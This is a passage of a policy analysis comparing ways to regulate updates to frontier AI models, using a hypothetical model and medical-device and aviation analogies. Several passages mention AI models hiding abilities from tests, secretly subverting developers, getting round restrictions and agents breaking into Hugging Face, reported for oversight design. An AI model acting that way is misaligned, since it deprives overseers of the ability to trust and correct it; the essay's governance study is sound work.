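| Tools | Tools that only read, such as web search | Tools that act, such as operating a computer or sending messages |
| Computing per answer | Up to twice the budget in the last full assessment | Anything more |
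| System prompt and filters | Changes that keep or tighten the limits on users | Looser limits for any group of users |

Before each allowed change, staff test how much the new version could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, how well it evades control, how many harmful and harmless requests it refuses, and how much it flatters users. They test it with the same tools, prompt and computing power that users will get, and the people who train Alder never see the test questions.

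Each danger score must be less than 10 points above the last fully assessed version's score, and the share of harmful requests that Alder refuses can fall at most 3 percentage points below that version's share. Only a new full assessment resets these baselines, so small changes can't add up unnoticed.

The developer keeps the last fully assessed version ready to run. If a change fails a later test, or the rate of serious misuse doubles, the developer returns all users to that version within 24 hours. It may make urgent repairs before testing them, as long as it tests them within five working days. It logs every change and tells users about it the same day.

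Under this plan, the developer could make the post-training update on day 120 if the new version scored 43 on the cyberattack test, against a baseline of 40, but it would have to announce the update. The computer-operating tool planned for day 150 would need a full assessment, which would have to start around day 122 if it took 20 business days. The fourfold computing budget on day 200 would need another assessment. The developer could avoid both delays by testing Alder before day 90 with a prototype of the tool and four times the computing, and asking for a wider plan. The chance to avoid delays would give it a commercial reason to test planned features early.

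The FDA decides whether a plan for a medical device is good enough, but no AI regulator approves such plans. In California, a large developer could bind itself by putting a plan into its safety framework, but it could later loosen the plan by publishing a new version and its reasons for the change.

Where a service discloses its word probabilities, outsiders could track them and look for changes on days when the developer announced none.

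The full assessments would take the most work, and the short tests would add a little to every update. A plan also protects only against dangers its writers thought of. OpenAI's tests in April 2025 did not measure flattery, so a plan built on those tests would have let the faulty update through. Companies may also not want plans. Few makers of AI medical devices have one, although they face long waits without it. The state AI acts do not require developers to wait for approval, so a voluntary plan would save them little.

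### Thresholds of computing or ability

California, New York, Illinois and the EU decide which models their laws cover by the amount of computing used to train them. A computing threshold could also decide when a duty starts, as Anthropic's 2023 rule about a fourfold rise did. But training compute is becoming a poor guide to danger, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many leading models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 would almost certainly have missed o1-mini.

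Training compute is also hard to define. Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to count the computing used to produce that text. They would also have to decide whether to count the work lost when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy. States could decide differently, so the same model might pass the threshold in one state and not in another.

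Duties triggered by a model's abilities address the danger directly, but someone has to measure those abilities first. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding them led to regulation. Even a company that looks may not get a clear answer. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but it acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing a new model's abilities with those of a known one is easier than judging whether it could replace a researcher.

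Kwon and Casper suggest two kinds of trigger that fit internal use better. One depends on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on its work or lets it reach sensitive systems. This matches the danger well, but regulators would struggle to verify the company's answers. The other takes effect once the company has used a set amount of computing to run a model. If the limit were 10^24 operations and Alder's staff used 5 × 10^22 a day, the duties would start on day 20, whatever the company called the work. This is easier to check and harder to avoid, but it would treat harmless office tasks the same as attempts to write malicious software.

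In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed thresholds for much more powerful systems. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want each company to prove that its safeguards are adequate whenever its models are about to pass an agreed limit. They would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in which a lower number is better. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 4, so the model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

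Anthropic suggested a similar measure in 2023 to estimate effective compute. But a developer can improve a product without improving this score. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. Alder's new tool and larger computing budget would not change its perplexity. OpenAI has published its own models' scores over time, but InfoCom notes that they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

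Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models, for example any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. An accountant can check that figure, and it changes less often than the technology. They estimate that five to ten firms in the United States build such models. A spending threshold determines which companies have duties but not when those duties apply, so a lawmaker would still need to tie them to dates, changes or incidents.

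### Safety cases before training

Some researchers want duties to start before a model exists. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), argues, like METR, that testing before release comes too late if someone can steal the model first. It adds that a model might recognise the tests and hide what it can do. It proposes that governments define which systems are too dangerous to build and require safety guarantees before development starts. It does not explain how a company could guarantee the safety of a model it hasn't trained. It also notes that some dangerous abilities appear only after release, which makes such a guarantee even harder.

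Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting, which is less than a guarantee. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In a safety case for training Alder, the developer might claim that the model can't reach the internet during training, support the claim with the design of the isolated computers and the results of staff's attempts to break out of them, and state what discovery would make the claim false. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use such arguments to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

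OpenAI adopted this idea for its own training in 2026. On 28 September, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. The company described full safety cases as a long-term aim and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings surprises.

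卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. The training team explains how it will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it. A member of another team then writes a dissenting report on weaknesses in the argument, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert. If staff discover something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they must start a plan to pause all the affected runs. The safety case has to stay true while training continues, as an EU signatory's Model Report does while a model is on sale.

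These rules address one of the failures at Boeing, where nobody had to repeat the safety analysis of MCAS after managers made the system stronger. They don't address another, because everyone who can stop a training run works for the company. Outsiders learn little while training continues. OpenAI's internal oversight committee can see the safety cases, auditors are supposed to get enough access to check them, and the public gets findings only after an investigation of a serious incident.

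OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Seven weeks later, the company extended its reviews. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal use and release) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next one. OpenAI also decided to train its frontier models without live internet access, and it now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems.

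These precautions slow companies down. In August, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while staff did smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour, Help Net Security reported. According to InfoCom, OpenAI complained that its later pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other companies had comparable standards. Anthropic delayed pre-training of new models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any security incident. A legal duty would reduce the competitive disadvantage because rivals would have to follow it too, at least within the same country.

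### Oversight from inside the company

Companies file incident reports after a failure, so the reports can come too late. Kwon and Casper add that regulators who see only failures cannot compare them with normal operation. They suggest that companies keep records of every modification, test and incident, which regulators could inspect periodically, and that automated tools monitor the systems as they run. Companies would have more work, and governments would need people who understand the records.

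OpenAI has tried something similar on its own models. After its long-running internal model got round restrictions, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, and found that a model that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in real use. It concluded that a useful test has to resemble real work, including how long the work takes. No test before release can fully resemble real work, since nobody yet knows how people will use the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with California's act, also covers some risks from internal use, but only those in which a model gets round oversight.

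Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company for months. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit them. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their evaluators may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs, and can talk to OpenAI's researchers. The first assessments concern training and internal use, which a release trigger misses.

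Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model secretly working against its developer:

- training did not reward it
- demanding tests do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- if a model planned it, its written reasoning would give it away

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish something it learned only from a conversation with staff if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

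These terms are much better than a week of access before a launch. Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's 12 September pledge of access equal to an employee's. The evaluators depend on OpenAI for access, and nothing obliges the company to invite them back when the pilot ends. A good test of the arrangement would be whether OpenAI invites them back after an unfavourable report.

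Auditors can also examine a company's procedures instead of its models, as Illinois will require from 2028. These audits can cover risks that come from the company itself, though a yearly audit may come too late to prevent harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan give careless handling of a secret training method and poor vetting of new employees as examples of risks that rules about models miss.

The companies themselves may soon set some of the standards. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Such a body could give auditors a common standard for judging safety cases, but it would also let three of the largest developers write the rules they are audited against.

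### What each design catches

The table applies the five designs to Alder. It assumes quarterly reports on days 90, 180 and 270, each covering everything up to the day before, and an evaluation team that arrives on day 0 on the same terms as Apollo's.

| Event | Quarterly report | Change plan | Threshold | Safety case for training | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0: staff start using Alder | Day 90 | No | Crossed earlier, during training | Before training | Yes |
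| Day 60: forty organisations get access | Day 90 | No | No | No | Outside their task |
| Day 90: general release | Day 180 | Full assessment first | No | No | Outside their task |
| Day 120: unannounced update | Day 180 | Short test first, and an announcement | Only if a test shows a crossing | Before the update, if it uses reinforcement learning | Perhaps, as the team leaves |
| Day 150: computer-operating tool | Day 180 | Full assessment first | Only if a test shows a crossing | No | No |
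| Day 200: four times the computing | Day 270 | Full assessment first | Only if a test shows a crossing | No | No |

Quarterly reports cover all six events, but the delay ranges from 30 to 90 days. The report on day 180 would describe the silent update two months after people started using it. The change plan is the only design that reliably acts before the three later changes reach users, but it doesn't cover the two months when only staff use Alder. The safety case covers that period best, because it starts before training.

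Forty organisations gain access on day 60, and only the quarterly report covers this, a month later. A lawmaker who replaced the release trigger with any of the other four designs would no longer have a duty triggered by that event.

Permanent evaluators with an ordinary employee's access could in principle see all six events. Incident reports would not cover any of them, because nothing has gone wrong yet.

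### How far devices and aircraft are a guide

The FDA can approve a change plan for fracture-detection software because everyone agrees what the software is for. If a new version finds more fractures without more false alarms, it is better. By contrast, an update that makes Alder better at chemistry helps both students and poisoners. The sample plan avoids this problem by limiting what Alder may help people do instead of defining what Alder is for. Such limits make it possible to show that a version is no more dangerous than the last one, but not to judge whether a small rise in danger is worth the benefit.

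Aviation regulators also have failure rates, which AI regulators lack for the worst harms. FAA staff could estimate one 737 MAX crash per 9,600 years of flying. Suppose that 30 frontier models had each been in service for a year without a catastrophe. By a standard statistical rule, we could be 95% confident only that the yearly risk per model was no higher than 10% (3 ÷ 30). No regulator would license an aircraft on that evidence, and ten years without a catastrophe across 30 models would lower the limit only to 1%. AI developers have to rely on tests, near misses and argument instead.

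Developers have better data on near misses than device makers. A company that hosts its own model knows exactly how many sessions its customers start, whereas the FDA usually has to guess how often doctors use a product. Suppose monitors flag 40 attempts by Alder to get round its restrictions in 8 million sessions before an update, and 70 in 7 million afterwards. The rate has doubled, from 5 to 10 per million, and the developer could know this within days. These counts depend on the monitors, which miss some cases, and OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

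A developer can also withdraw a hosted model much faster than an airline can repair a fleet. OpenAI returned ChatGPT's users to an older version in about a day, while American airlines could not fly the MAX for about 20 months. This is a good reason to let developers make small changes under a plan, since they can undo most mistakes quickly. But developers can't withdraw published weights or a stolen model this way, and withdrawal comes too late if the damage happens before they respond. For example, OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

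Medical devices and aircraft need approval before sale, but frontier models do not. The EU's AI Office comes closest to a licensing authority because it can restrict or recall a model, but companies do not need its permission to release one. Without such an authority, developers approve their own plans for changing a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think banks are a better comparison than drugs, because a bank's own processes can make a safe product risky overnight, and regulators supervise banks continuously. An AI company resembles a bank in this respect if it can change its model's weights, tools and prompt in an afternoon.

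David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, points to nuclear plants and busy airports as examples for AI companies. According to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he argued in October 2026 that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and that AI companies need backup systems that stop human errors from becoming disasters. He doesn't think new laws alone would bring this about. Boeing's experience partly supports him, because it had adopted a safety management system and still had a gap in safety culture between its managers and its other staff.

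### A gate that regulators can staff

There is a good case for a simple, well-enforced release trigger over a fuller system that regulators cannot run. The FAA could not employ enough specialists, so it let Boeing's own engineers do much of the checking. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that even a well-funded AI regulator would be short of time and technical skill for years.

Reviewing updates as well as new models could require far more staff. Suppose a regulator employs ten specialists, a full review takes two of them four weeks, and each works 48 weeks a year. They can complete 60 reviews a year (10 × 48 ÷ 8). If ten developers each release four new models a year, the regulator can review all 40. If it also had to review an update from each developer every two weeks, it would face another 260 reviews a year and need 50 specialists. With only ten, it would have to skim the reports or delegate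 the work to the companies.

A gate must also involve a real check, but the state acts require only a document. With the same staff, requiring 40 models a year to pass a proper review would probably do more for safety than collecting 300 reports that nobody reads.

But even a perfect gate would not have stopped most of the attack on Hugging Face, because the model behind most of it was never due for release. The MAX also passed its gate, with a safety analysis that described a weaker version of MCAS. The case for a simple gate is therefore strongest when the alternative is making officials review every update, and much weaker when the alternative is a set of duties that need few officials. A company can compare each version with the last one it fully assessed, announce its changes and log them, all at its own expense. A regulator with ten specialists could ask for a log only after an incident,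 a tip from an employee or an unannounced change that outsiders had measured.
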